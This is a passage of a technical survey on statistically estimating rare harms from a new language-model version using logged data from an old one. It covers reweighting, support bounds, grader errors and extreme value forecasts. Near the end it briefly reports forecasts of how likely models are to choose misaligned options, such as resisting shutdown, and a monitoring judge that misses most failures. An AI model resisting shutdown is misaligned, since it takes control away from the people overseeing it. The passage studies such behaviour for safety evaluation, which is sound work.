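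The tail-run test is simpler. The analyst sorts all outcomes from most to least severe and counts how many come from the new version before the first one from the old version. If the versions are equally harmful and have equally many records, the chance of a run of at least five is 1 in 32. For a new harm worse than anything the old version causes, about 900,000 records from each version give a 95% chance of such a run. But one equally severe outcome from the old version can end the run immediately, and in the running example the old version has 100 severe harms.

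In simulations by Arias-Castro and Wang, the tail-run test did better than their version of higher criticism when shifted observations were extremely rare. Higher criticism is the safer choice when the old version also causes some severe harms.

No test can detect a rare harm that barely stands out from ordinary outcomes. For normally distributed scores, Huang shows that higher criticism succeeds in the sparse case wherever the best possible test does. With $e = n^{-\beta}$ and $\beta$ between 1/2 and 3/4, the smallest detectable shift for large samples is about

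$$\sqrt{2\left(\beta - \tfrac12\right)\log n}$$

standard deviations. For 10 million records and a harm in one conversation in 100,000, $\beta$ is 5/7 and the shift is 2.6 standard deviations. Real severity scores are mostly zeros and far from normal, so this is only a rough guide.

Both tests need a single score that ranks outcomes correctly, because a harm scored too low won't appear in the tail.

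### Learning from examples of the harm

Labelled examples can replace a severity score. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal, 2024) presents a test for rare cells, such as tumour cells in blood, based on measurements of individual cells. The test uses a sample of ordinary cells and a sample of the rare type. It divides the measurements into bins and, for each bin, estimates the ratio of the proportion of rare cells that fall in it to the proportion of ordinary cells that do. It then averages these ratios, minus one, over the cells in a new sample and rejects the hypothesis that they are all ordinary if the average is too high.

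Let $f_0$ be the density of ordinary outcomes and $f_1$ that of the contamination, here the rare harm. Gaucher and colleagues first show what is possible when both are known and ordinary outcomes can occur everywhere. The smallest detectable fraction is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\sigma^2}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_{f_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{f_1}{f_0} - 1\Big)^2\Big].$$

If the old version causes a certain harm once in 100,000 conversations, $\sigma^2$ for that harm is about 100,000. With 10 million records, the smallest detectable increase in the harm's rate is then of order one in a million, the same as the error when the rate is estimated by counting cases. If the harm falls in a region where ordinary outcomes never occur, one case is enough to reject the hypothesis that the two versions have the same distribution, and the detectable fraction is of order $1/n$.

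To check these rates, they simulated two groups of points in two dimensions and estimated how the detectable fraction fell as the sample size $n$ grew. An exponent of −0.5 means the fraction shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. The labelled-example test in the table sets its threshold by resampling.

| Distance between the groups | Exponent, MMD | Exponent, labelled examples | Extra data to detect a tenth of the fraction, MMD | Extra data, labelled examples |
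|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | −0.51 | −0.95 | 91 times | 11 times |
| Medium | −0.52 | −0.76 | 84 times | 21 times |
| Small | −0.50 | −0.70 | 100 times | 27 times |

The MMD results closely match the $1/e^2$ argument, but the smallest fraction in the simulations was 3 in 10,000, 30 times the rate of the harm in the running example. MMD did better than the labelled-example test when the groups were close together and samples were small.

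The paper doesn't make clear whether its simulations used the full MMD test or a faster approximation that uses far fewer pairs of records. The approximation should give an exponent of about −0.25, so the simulations probably used the full test.

In real blood samples of 10,000 cells, one cell type made up about 1% of cells, and the labelled-example test detected it more than 75% of the time. MMD had low power for all four cell types studied, including three that made up 11% to 24% of cells.

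Learning where the harm lies also helps when harmless outcomes change, as they do with almost any new model. In another simulation, Gaucher and colleagues drew ordinary training points equally from two clusters. The test never raised a false alarm when they shifted the proportions to as much as 90:10 in the new sample, but it always did when the training proportions were 90:10 and the new sample's were equal. A cluster that is rare in training can look like contamination when it becomes common.

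Their simulations used at least 300 labelled examples of the contamination. The developer in the running example has only 100, and all of them are harms that the old version already causes, so they may not help in recognising a new kind of harm. The learned test locations of Jitkrittum and colleagues have a similar limitation, because the records used to choose them must contain enough examples of the harm for the search to find it.

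## How rare a harm can reweighted logs measure?

A developer who could observe both versions would almost always detect a new one-in-100,000 harm by counting cases in about a million conversations from each. Before release, the developer has only the old version's log, so the precision of the reweighted estimate depends on the density ratio in the conversations that end in harm.

### The relative error of a weighted harm rate

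Let $h_i$ be 1 if record $i$ ended in severe harm and 0 otherwise. The weighted estimate of the new version's harm rate $p$ is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i h_i.$$

Since $\pi_0 w = \pi$, each term has mean $p$ and mean square

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2 h] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w h] = p\,\bar w_H,$$

where $\bar w_H$ is the average density ratio among the new version's harmful cases. The variance of $\hat p$ is therefore $(p\,\bar w_H - p^2)/n$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

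$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat p)}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar w_H - p}{np}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar w_H}{np}}.$$

For identical versions $\bar w_H = 1$, and this is the relative error of an ordinary count. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that this error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that an event with probability $10^{-5}$ needs around a million samples. That many samples would contain about 10 cases, for which the formula gives a relative error of 32%.

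The next table uses 10 million records. The last column solves the formula for the harm rate at which the relative error reaches 50%.

| Average ratio in harmful cases | Relative error at 1 in 100,000 | Rarest harm with an error of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 10 | 32% | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 316% | 1 in 2,500 |

If every harmful case has the same ratio $w$, the log contains about $np/w$ harmful cases. At a ratio of 1,000, that is an average of 0.1, so about nine logs in ten contain no harmful cases and the estimate is zero. Most of the other logs contain one, which makes the estimate ten times too high. Reducing the error to 10% would take 10 billion conversations.

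This problem can occur even when the overall effective sample size is large. Suppose the two versions differ only in one reply, which always causes harm. The new version gives it in one of every 100,000 conversations, 1,000 times as often as the old one. The average ratio over all the new version's replies is only 1.01, so the effective sample size is 99% of the log, but the estimated harm rate still has a relative error of 316%. The overall effective sample size may also be tiny while the estimate for crisis harms is good, if the versions differ greatly in how they chat about recipes but answer people in crisis in the same way.

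A more useful check is to compute the effective sample size from the harmful records alone, since the relative error is roughly one over its square root. If 99 of the 100 harmful records have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 8.5 and the relative error is about 34%. Even this check understates the error, because the harmful cases with the largest ratios are the ones most likely to be missing from the log.

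For long replies, the ratios are probably as extreme in harmful cases as in others. In the earlier example, where two versions choose between two words at each position, the average ratio is about 145 for 500-token replies and 21,000 for 1,000-token replies. If harm is unrelated to the choice of words, the relative errors at these lengths are about 120% and 1,450%.

### When reweighting makes rare harms easier to measure

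A density ratio below 1 in the harmful cases reduces the error. The ideal source of data would be a model that wrote only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the new version writes them. Every ratio would then equal $p$, and the formula would give an error of zero.

Nobody can build that model exactly, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a useful approximation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They added a vector to a model's internal activations that made it less likely to refuse, sampled replies from this unsafe version, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original model would reply harmfully to a given request. They also mixed in some of the original model's probabilities, which guarantees overlap. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Plain sampling would have a relative error of about 450%.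 For reweighting to reduce that to 50%, the average ratio in harmful cases would have to be about 1/80.

Rare-event researchers say that an estimator has "bounded relative error" if its relative error stays below a fixed limit as the event becomes rarer. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) applies this definition to failures in power grids. For an estimator that uses a log of fixed size to meet it, the average ratio $\bar w_H$ would have to fall in proportion to $p$. That won't happen with a deployed model's log, because no developer would release a model steered towards harm to get better data. The method of Angell and colleagues also relies on a judge that scores the text, so it can't measure injuries to users.

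The formula implies that reweighted logs are much better for confirming that an old harm has declined than for detecting a new one, which matters for a release decision. If the new version gives a known harmful reply half as often as the old one, the ratio is 0.5 and the 100 logged harms measure the improvement with an error of about 10%. If the new version causes a harm that was almost absent before, the ratio is huge and the estimate is much less precise.

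### A harm the old version almost never causes

Suppose the new version, used as a coding assistant, writes a certain deletion command in one reply out of 5,000, and 5% of those commands destroy a user's data. This adds one severe harm per 100,000 conversations. If the old version writes the command once in 50 million replies, each logged reply containing it gets a weight of 10,000. About 99 in 100 logs of 10 million conversations contain no harm from the command, so the weighted estimate of its contribution is zero. In the remaining log, the estimate is 1 in 1,000, or 100 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because the estimates average to the true rate across many logs, but the estimate from each log is badly wrong.

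The doubly robust correction doesn't help, because its residuals and outcome model both come from the log, which almost certainly has no harmful record with this command. Wang and colleagues' error formula for the doubly robust estimator assumes finite density ratios, so it doesn't apply if the old version could never write the command.

An outcome model with outside knowledge might correctly predict a 5% chance of data loss, but we can't confirm the prediction from the log, because every residual in the log would be the same if the model predicted 0.5% instead.

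### What do zero harms rule out?

If the log's 10 million records contain no cases of some severe harm, the old version's rate $p_0$ is below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. This follows from the same rule that gave 300,000 conversations for a one-in-100,000 harm.

For the new version the weighted estimate is zero, and so is its estimated standard error, which an analyst could mistake for perfect precision. To say anything about the new version's rate, the analyst needs a limit on the density ratio. If no harmful case has a ratio above $W$, then

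$$p = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w h] \le W p_0.$$

With $W = 10$, the clean log puts an upper limit of 3 in a million on the new version's harm rate. With $W = 1{,}000$, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the harm rate in the running example. If the new version can write replies that the old one could not, no finite $W$ covers them.

### Bounds for replies outside the logs' support

Call a response supported if the old version gives it with positive probability. Let $r(x,a)$ be the probability of harm after response $a$ in context $x$. The new version's harm rate has two parts:

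$$p = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0} \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big]}_{p_S} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x) = 0} \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big]}_{p_U}.$$

The log can be used to estimate $p_S$, the harms per conversation that follow supported responses. It contains nothing about $p_U$. But a probability of harm lies between 0 and 1, so $p_U$ is at most the share of the new version's responses that are unsupported,

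$$u = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x) = 0} \pi(a \mid x)\Big], \qquad \text{and so} \qquad p_S \le p \le p_S + u.$$

Finding such limits without a point estimate is called partial identification. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) derives these limits as a special case and relates them to bounds by Manski. Without further assumptions the limits are sharp, because the log would look the same whether the unsupported replies were all harmless or all harmful. More records from the same policy can't narrow the gap between the limits, as *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves in a related setting. Narrowing it requires either an assumption about unsupported replies or data from a policy that sometimes gives them.

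*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) goes further and states that a single gap in support makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they have no common region, but its argument shows only that the ratio does not exist inside the gap. The supported part $p_S$ can still be estimated, so the bound is useful when $u$ is small.

The share $u$ of unsupported replies has to be very small to measure a rare harm. If $p_S$ is 1 in 100,000 and 0.2% of the new version's replies are unsupported, the new version's harm rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500. In the earlier truncation example, each token has a 0.1% chance of being one the old version would have discarded, so 39% of 500-token replies are unsupported and the upper bound on the harm rate is above 39%. To bring $u$ below 1 in 100,000 for replies of that length, the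 chance per token would have to be below about 1 in 50 million.

The developer can measure $u$ without users by letting the new version reply to logged contexts and checking each token against the set that the old version would have kept. If 300,000 sampled replies are all supported, $u$ is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. When both versions split text into the same tokens, the developer can do better by adding up the probability that the new version assigns to tokens the old one would have discarded, at each position up to and including the reply's first unsupported token. The average of these sums over replies is an unbiased estimate of $u$, and it can be positive even if every sampled reply was supported.

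The same argument applies if the developer uses weighting only up to a threshold ratio $\tau$, as the SWITCH estimator does, and treats all other replies as unsupported. The share $u$ then includes every reply with a ratio above $\tau$. The threshold limits the noise, but the bound becomes very wide for long replies. In the two-word example with 1,000 tokens, about 27% of the new version's replies have a ratio above 1,000. The threshold would have to be roughly 100 million to leave out fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies.

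A developer may be able to bound the difference between two candidates' harm rates more narrowly than either rate alone. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows that if both policies give an unsupported response equally often in the same context, its unknown outcome cancels out of the difference. Suppose both candidates write the same unsupported command in 2% of replies to the same contexts, and one also writes a second unsupported command in another 0.1%, where the other gives a supported reply. The difference in harm rates is then uncertain by 0.1 percentage points because of these commands, while each candidate's own rate is uncertain by at least 2 points. That 0.1 points is still 100 times the harm rate in the running example, and the developer can't use the cancellation to show that either candidate is safe.

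### Can smoothness narrow the bounds?

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that, for each action, the average outcome is Lipschitz in the context, with a constant $L$ that the analyst chooses. For text, a developer would have to apply the assumption to context–response pairs. Writing $z$ for an unsupported pair and $z_j$ for the supported ones, the upper bound on the probability of harm is

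$$r(z) \le \min_j \big[r(z_j) + L\, d(z, z_j)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance. The bound is therefore low only if some supported pair is both close and safe. The lower bound subtracts $L\,d(z, z_j)$ and takes the maximum. Khan and colleagues prove that these limits are the best possible under the assumption, and that an analyst can compute them without solving a large optimisation problem.

If 1% of the new version's replies are unsupported, the upper bounds on their harm must average below 0.001 to guarantee that they add less than 1 in 100,000 to the harm rate. With $L = 1$, their average distance from the nearest supported pairs must be below 0.001, even if those pairs are perfectly safe. The assumption must also hold for every danger. If a 5,000 mg recommendation has a 5% chance of causing severe harm and is 0.001 away from a harmless 500 mg one, $L$ must be at least 50. Any reply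 farther than 0.02 from all supported replies then has an upper bound of 1, the same as without the assumption.

The bounds are also hard to estimate. The best possible mean squared error shrinks as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions. With constants set to 1, the root mean squared error at 10 million records is 0.005 in one dimension and 0.54 in 24 dimensions. The simple bound $p_S + u$ avoids this problem because it needs no model of outcomes.

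In one experiment, Khan and colleagues turned a classification data set about yeast proteins into a log and set every action probability below 0.05 to zero, much as language models discard unlikely tokens. They counted an interval as correct if it came within 0.01 of the true average. With $L = 4$, 68% of intervals were correct at 1,000 records and 98% at 10,000. With the stronger assumption $L = 2$, the share rose to 86% at 5,000 records, then fell to 10% at 10,000 because the fitted outcome model usually violated the assumed limit. An assumption that is too strong can therefore seem sound until the log is large enough to show that it is false. The tolerance of 0.01 is 1,000 times the harm rate in the running example.

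We can instead assume that harm never decreases as some quantity, such as the dose, increases. The harm rate at a dose above any in the log is then at least the highest rate at a logged dose, but it could still be as high as 1.

### Reweighting the whole severity distribution

Instead of embedding the harm distribution, an analyst can reweight its cumulative distribution function, $F(t)$, which is the probability of a severity of at most $t$. Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate it by

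$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, \mathbf{1}\{y_i \le t\}$$

and then read off any summary of the distribution they need. One common summary is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level $\alpha$, the CVaR of a severity score is the average severity among the worst $1 - \alpha$ of outcomes, so CVaR at 0.99 is the average of the worst 1%.

They prove that if $\hat F$ is capped at 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its error at every threshold is at most

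$$\frac{4\, w_{\max} \log(4/\delta)}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] \log(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest density ratio. The table gives this bound for 10 million records and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Versions compared | Largest ratio | Second moment | Error bound | Multiple of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 0.0019 | 190 |
| Crisis-line example | 4 | 2 | 0.0027 | 270 |
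| Casual reply once in 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 0.024 | 2,400 |

Even if the two versions were identical, it would take about 350 billion records for the bound to reach 1 in 100,000. Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that no estimator can improve on the worst-case uniform error by more than a constant factor.

A guarantee for CVaR is weaker still, because an error in $F$ can change CVaR by up to $D/(1 - \alpha)$ times as much, where $D$ is the length of the severity scale. On a scale from 0 to 10 with identical versions, the guaranteed error is 0.04 for the worst half of outcomes, 1.9 for the worst 1%, and 1,900 for the worst 1 in 100,000. The last guarantee is meaningless because no error on this scale can exceed 10. The 2021 paper's CVaR experiments used the worst half, where the guarantee is much stronger.

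These bounds are loose in the tail because, like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, they also cover the noisy thresholds near the median. For a single severe threshold, the relative-error formula applies only if the analyst estimates the upper tail directly, as the 2022 paper suggests. Suppose the second moment is 2 and the average ratio in harmful cases is 4. Estimating the tail directly, by adding up the weights of the harmful records, gives a typical error of 2 in a million, or 20% of the harm rate. Computing $1 - \hat F(t)$ instead gives a typical error of about 320 in a million, because it includes the random error in the total weight of nearly 10 million harmless records.

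Capping $\hat F$ at 1 makes this worse. In about half of all logs, the harmless weights add up to more than $n$, and the capped estimate of the harm rate is then exactly zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ avoids this. The doubly robust version has a similar fault, because it can decrease as severity rises. The 2021 paper replaces it with its running maximum, which can only raise $\hat F$ and so can only lower the estimated share of severe outcomes.

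### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the harm labels are correct. Suppose instead that a grader catches 90% of severe harms and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Among 10 million conversations with 100 severe harms, it flags 90 of the harms and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so over 99% of its flags are false.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest handles a milder form of this problem. For a violation rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of all flags are false. The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction,

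$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f},$$

where $q$ is the share of flagged conversations, $f$ the false-positive rate and $s$ the sensitivity, the share of real cases that the grader catches. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of $q$. In the running example, $f$ is 99% of $q$. If the true false-positive rate is 0.101% and the developer believes it is 0.1%, the corrected harm rate is about twice the true one.

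The developer could check a random sample by hand. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the average difference between the grader's labels and human labels in the checked sample. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples. By its formulas, with 10,000 human-checked records, the typical error is about 35 times the harm rate for Rogan–Gladen and 32 times for prediction-powered inference. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference multiplies the grader's contribution by a constant, and the best constant here is about 0.009. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the harms that people found, but 10,000 random records contain only 0.1 harms on average.

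Having people review all 10,090 flagged conversations is much more efficient. If they make no mistakes, they confirm 90 harms, and dividing by a sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100. Their review removes the false alarms, but the estimate still depends entirely on the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model judge monitoring transaction agents in production caught only about a fifth of failures. At that sensitivity, 90 confirmed harms would imply about 450 in total. According to the paper, a flag rate of zero also gives no bound on the true rate without independent human labels.

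People have to read some unflagged conversations to find missed harms. Dobi and colleagues sample items with a probability that rises with a risk score, and weight each one by the inverse of that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. A missed harm with a high score is likely to be sampled and gets a modest weight, but one with a low score is seldom sampled and gets a very large weight. The estimate therefore has the same weakness as one based on large density ratios.

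Comparing versions removes some of the grader's error. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, shows that if two groups have the same error rates, the false positives cancel on average and the difference in rates is multiplied by $s - f$, here 0.899. The false positives still add noise. If the density ratio has a second moment of 2 and is unrelated to the false positives, the weighted difference between the versions has a typical error of about 1 in 100,000, which is as large as the harm rate.

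The grader's error rates may also differ between the two versions. If the new version's writing style raises the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.101%, the overall flag rate rises about as much as it would if the new version caused one extra harm per 100,000 conversations.

### How far can wrong labels move the MMD?

Wrong outcome labels affect the MMD in the same way. Under a Gaussian kernel, changing one record's outcome moves its feature vector by at most $\sqrt 2$. If a share $\eta$ of each version's outcomes is mislabelled, each embedding moves by at most $\sqrt 2\,\eta$ and the MMD changes by at most $2\sqrt 2\,\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1\%$, the bound on the change in the MMD is 0.0028, which is 200 times the largest MMD that a new one-in-100,000 harm can cause.

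In *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data*, Nafshi and Makar (2023) derive sharp bounds for a different mistake, in which a known share $\epsilon$ of one group's records is filed under the other, not necessarily at random. This could happen in a staged release if a logging error attributed some of the new version's conversations to the old one.

Let $P_X$ and $P_Y$ be the true outcome distributions of the two groups, $P_{X'}$ and $P_{Y'}$ the recorded ones, and $P_C$ the unknown distribution of the misfiled records. For groups of equal size, the true difference between the embeddings is

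$$\mu_X - \mu_Y = (1 - \epsilon)\,\mu_{X'} - (1 + \epsilon)\,\mu_{Y'} + 2\epsilon\,\mu_C.$$

The upper bound on the MMD comes from the choice of misfiled records that makes the corrected groups as different as possible, and the lower bound from the choice that makes them as similar as possible. Searching every subset is infeasible, so Nafshi and Makar rank the records in the contaminated group by the witness function. They move the records that most resemble the other group back to it for the upper bound, and those that resemble it least for the lower bound. They move the records in several small steps and recompute the witness function after each one.

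The resulting interval can be informative when $\epsilon$ is small compared with the real difference, but for a rare harm $\epsilon$ is usually too large. By the formula, misfiling 0.1% of the records can change the MMD by up to 0.0028 under a Gaussian kernel, the same limit as for wrong outcome labels. In a group of 10 million records, that is 10,000 misfiled records, which could include all 100 harmful conversations.

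## Can extreme value theory estimate harms worse than any in the logs?

Counting and reweighting can only measure harms that occur in the log. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that insurers and flood engineers rely on, estimates losses larger than any on record. It works because the tails of most standard distributions take one of three shapes, so we can use the largest observed values to estimate how the tail continues.

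### Extending a tail beyond the data

A number called the tail index, $g$, distinguishes the three shapes. If $g$ is negative, losses have a finite maximum. If $g = 0$, as for the normal distribution, large losses become rare very quickly. If $g$ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the probability of a loss above $t$ falls roughly in proportion to $t^{-1/g}$. Doubling $t$ then divides that probability by about four if $g = 0.5$, but only by about two if $g = 1$.

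The Hill estimator measures the index of a heavy tail from the $k$ largest outcomes. With outcomes sorted so that $y_{(1)}$ is the largest, it is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{y_{(i)}}{y_{(k+1)}}.$$

Above a high threshold $u$, the logarithm of $y/u$ is approximately exponential with mean $g$, so the estimator averages those logarithms. Let $q(1-p)$ be the loss that a share $p$ of conversations exceed. The analyst extends the tail with

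$$q(1-p) \approx q(1-k/n)\left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{g}.$$

Suppose a log of 10 million conversations records financial losses, and the 200th largest is 50 units. The developer wants to estimate the loss that one conversation in 100 million exceeds. The log would contain 0.1 such cases on average, so $k/(np) = 200/0.1 = 2{,}000$. If $g = 0.5$, the estimated loss is $50 \times 2{,}000^{0.5}$, or about 2,200 units. If $g = 0.7$, it is about 10,200.

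Each 0.1 added to $g$ roughly doubles the estimated loss. Without reweighting, the standard error of the Hill estimate is about $g/\sqrt{k}$, here 0.035, so a 95% interval for $g$ around 0.5 gives losses from about 1,300 to 3,800 units. That interval assumes that the tail already has its final shape at 50 units. A larger $k$ reduces the noise but includes smaller losses, for which the approximation may be poor. Analysts usually plot the estimate against $k$ and choose a value from the first range of $k$ where the estimate is stable.

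### Reweighting the tail

The old version's largest losses describe the old version's tail. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, adapted the Hill estimator to treatments that only some people received. In the notation for model versions, their causal Hill estimator is

$$\hat g_\pi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i:\, y_i > \hat u} w_i \log\frac{y_i}{\hat u},$$

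where $\hat u$ is the weighted estimate of the loss that a share $k/n$ of the new version's conversations would exceed. In their setting, $w_i$ is one over the probability of the treatment for people who received it, and zero for everyone else. They extrapolate the tail under each treatment and subtract one extreme quantile from the other, which gives the extremal quantile treatment effect.

The method assumes no unmeasured confounding and treatment probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1. Both outcome distributions must be continuous and heavy-tailed, and must approach their limiting tail shape at a regular rate. The theory also limits how far an analyst can extrapolate, because $\log(np)$ must stay small relative to $\sqrt{k}$ as the sample grows.

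In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 records, the estimator had the lowest mean squared error in almost every setting, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time. But the simulated outcomes came from standard heavy-tailed distributions, and even the most extreme targets were losses that about 0.6 records would exceed on average. The example above extrapolates further, to a loss that only 0.1 records would exceed on average.

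Deuber and colleagues also estimated the effect of college on high wages, using 805 American men who had finished high school, 432 of whom went to college. With $k = 85$, the estimated effect on hourly wages at age 30 was larger at the 99.9th percentile than at the 99th. At the two highest percentiles, the confidence intervals were much narrower than those of an earlier method that does not extrapolate. Nobody can check these estimates against the truth, and unmeasured ability might explain part of the effect.

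When comparing model versions, the density ratio adds noise, as it did for harm rates. If the ratios are unrelated to the size of losses within the tail, the standard error of the index becomes roughly $g\sqrt{\bar w_T/k}$, where $\bar w_T$ is the average ratio among the new version's tail cases. With an average ratio of 4, the interval in the example widens to 780 to 6,400 units. The two-word example had an average ratio of 145 at 500 tokens, which gives a standard error of 0.43, almost as large as the index.

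If no density ratio exceeds some $W$, the developer can avoid estimating the new version's tail. The earlier bound $p \le W p_0$ then holds for losses above any threshold, so

$$q_\pi(1-p) \le q_0(1-p/W).$$

With $W = 10$, the new version's one-in-100-million loss is at most the old version's one-in-a-billion loss, which is about 7,100 units at $g = 0.5$. The same inequality implies that the new version's tail index can't exceed the old version's. So if the new version's true tail is heavier, the ratios for its replies must be unbounded, and the causal Hill estimator has no guarantee in that case.

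### Do all users share one tail?

A group can have much larger losses than the overall quantile suggests. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to people with given characteristics, assuming that high quantiles are linear functions of those characteristics. Under a mild further condition, every group then has the same tail index, so the analyst can estimate it from everyone's data even though the groups' losses differ in size.

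On the same wage data, they estimated an index of 0.25 with college and 0.15 without. The estimated effect of college on the 99th percentile of hourly wages ranged from about $10 to $30, depending mainly on region and a test score. The method for the whole population gave $18.

Extrapolation didn't always help in the simulations. With 1,000 records and a target that an average of 0.5 records would exceed, weighted quantile regression without extrapolation was more accurate in two of the three models. In those two, the errors of the two extrapolating estimators were 1.3 to 2.4 times as large. With 50,000 records, both estimators were more accurate than the regression in every case.

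The shared index is a strong assumption for a chatbot, because the same index would have to hold for people in crisis and people asking for recipes. Estimating a separate index for the crisis group would leave fewer tail records to use. According to the paper, weak overlap makes this worse, because extreme treatment probabilities reduce an effective sample size that is already small in the tail.

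### Severity has to be a quantity

The Hill estimate depends on where the scale's zero is, and a severity score, unlike money, may not have a natural zero. If losses above 50 units followed an exact power law with a tail index of 0.5, and a developer added 50 units to every loss, perhaps for the cost of handling a complaint, the true index would stay at 0.5. But the Hill estimate would fall to about 0.31, and the extrapolated loss would be about 1,030 units instead of 2,290.

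Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, remove this dependence by measuring outcomes from a threshold within the data. With a lower threshold $u$ and a higher threshold $v$, they average

$$\log\frac{y_i - u}{v - u}$$

over the outcomes above $v$, with the same kind of weights as before. Any constant added to all outcomes cancels. They also rewrite the extrapolation formula in terms of differences between quantiles, since the original would still depend on the constant.

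In their simulations, the new estimates stayed stable as the shift in the outcomes grew to 30 units, while the coverage of the original method's confidence intervals dropped rapidly. The new estimates are more variable, however, because only the outcomes above the higher threshold contribute to the index.

If the severity scale is arbitrary, the estimate is still arbitrary after this correction. Squaring every score doubles the tail index, and nobody can say whether a 9 is three times or nine times as bad as a 3. Many scores also have a maximum, which the formula can exceed. If the 200th highest score on a scale from 0 to 10 is 7 and the Hill estimate is 0.15, the formula predicts a severity of about 22. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for their harm estimates gives only five scores, from 0 to 1. If more than $k$ replies receive the top score, every logarithm in the Hill estimator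 is zero, and so is the estimated index.

The fit also needs many moderate harms measured on the same scale. In the running example, 100 labels of just "severe" contain no information about the shape of the tail. The developer would need measured sizes for a few hundred losses or injuries, and logs seldom include such measurements.

### Forecasting replies instead of injuries

For harms that a grader can recognise in the text, extreme value theory can extrapolate from a continuous quantity even if no harmful reply has occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's reply to it shows a given behavior. A query with a probability of 0.001 of eliciting a harmful reply usually gets a harmless one, but it is a thousand times more likely to produce harm than a query with a probability of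 0.000001.

They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that the upper tail of these scores has an extreme value index of zero. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score then falls nearly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to rarer queries.

If one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001, then $-\log p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Extrapolating along a straight line multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in rarity, giving 5.2 and then 3.9. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore $e^{-3.9}$, or about 2%.

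The main tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

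Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the same study, reports that 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were correct to within one order of magnitude. Jones and colleagues report 72% over a wider range of settings. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

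Forecasts were more accurate for misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist a shutdown. The average error in predicting the highest probability of such a choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no query in the evaluation set has exceeded a probability of 0.5. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

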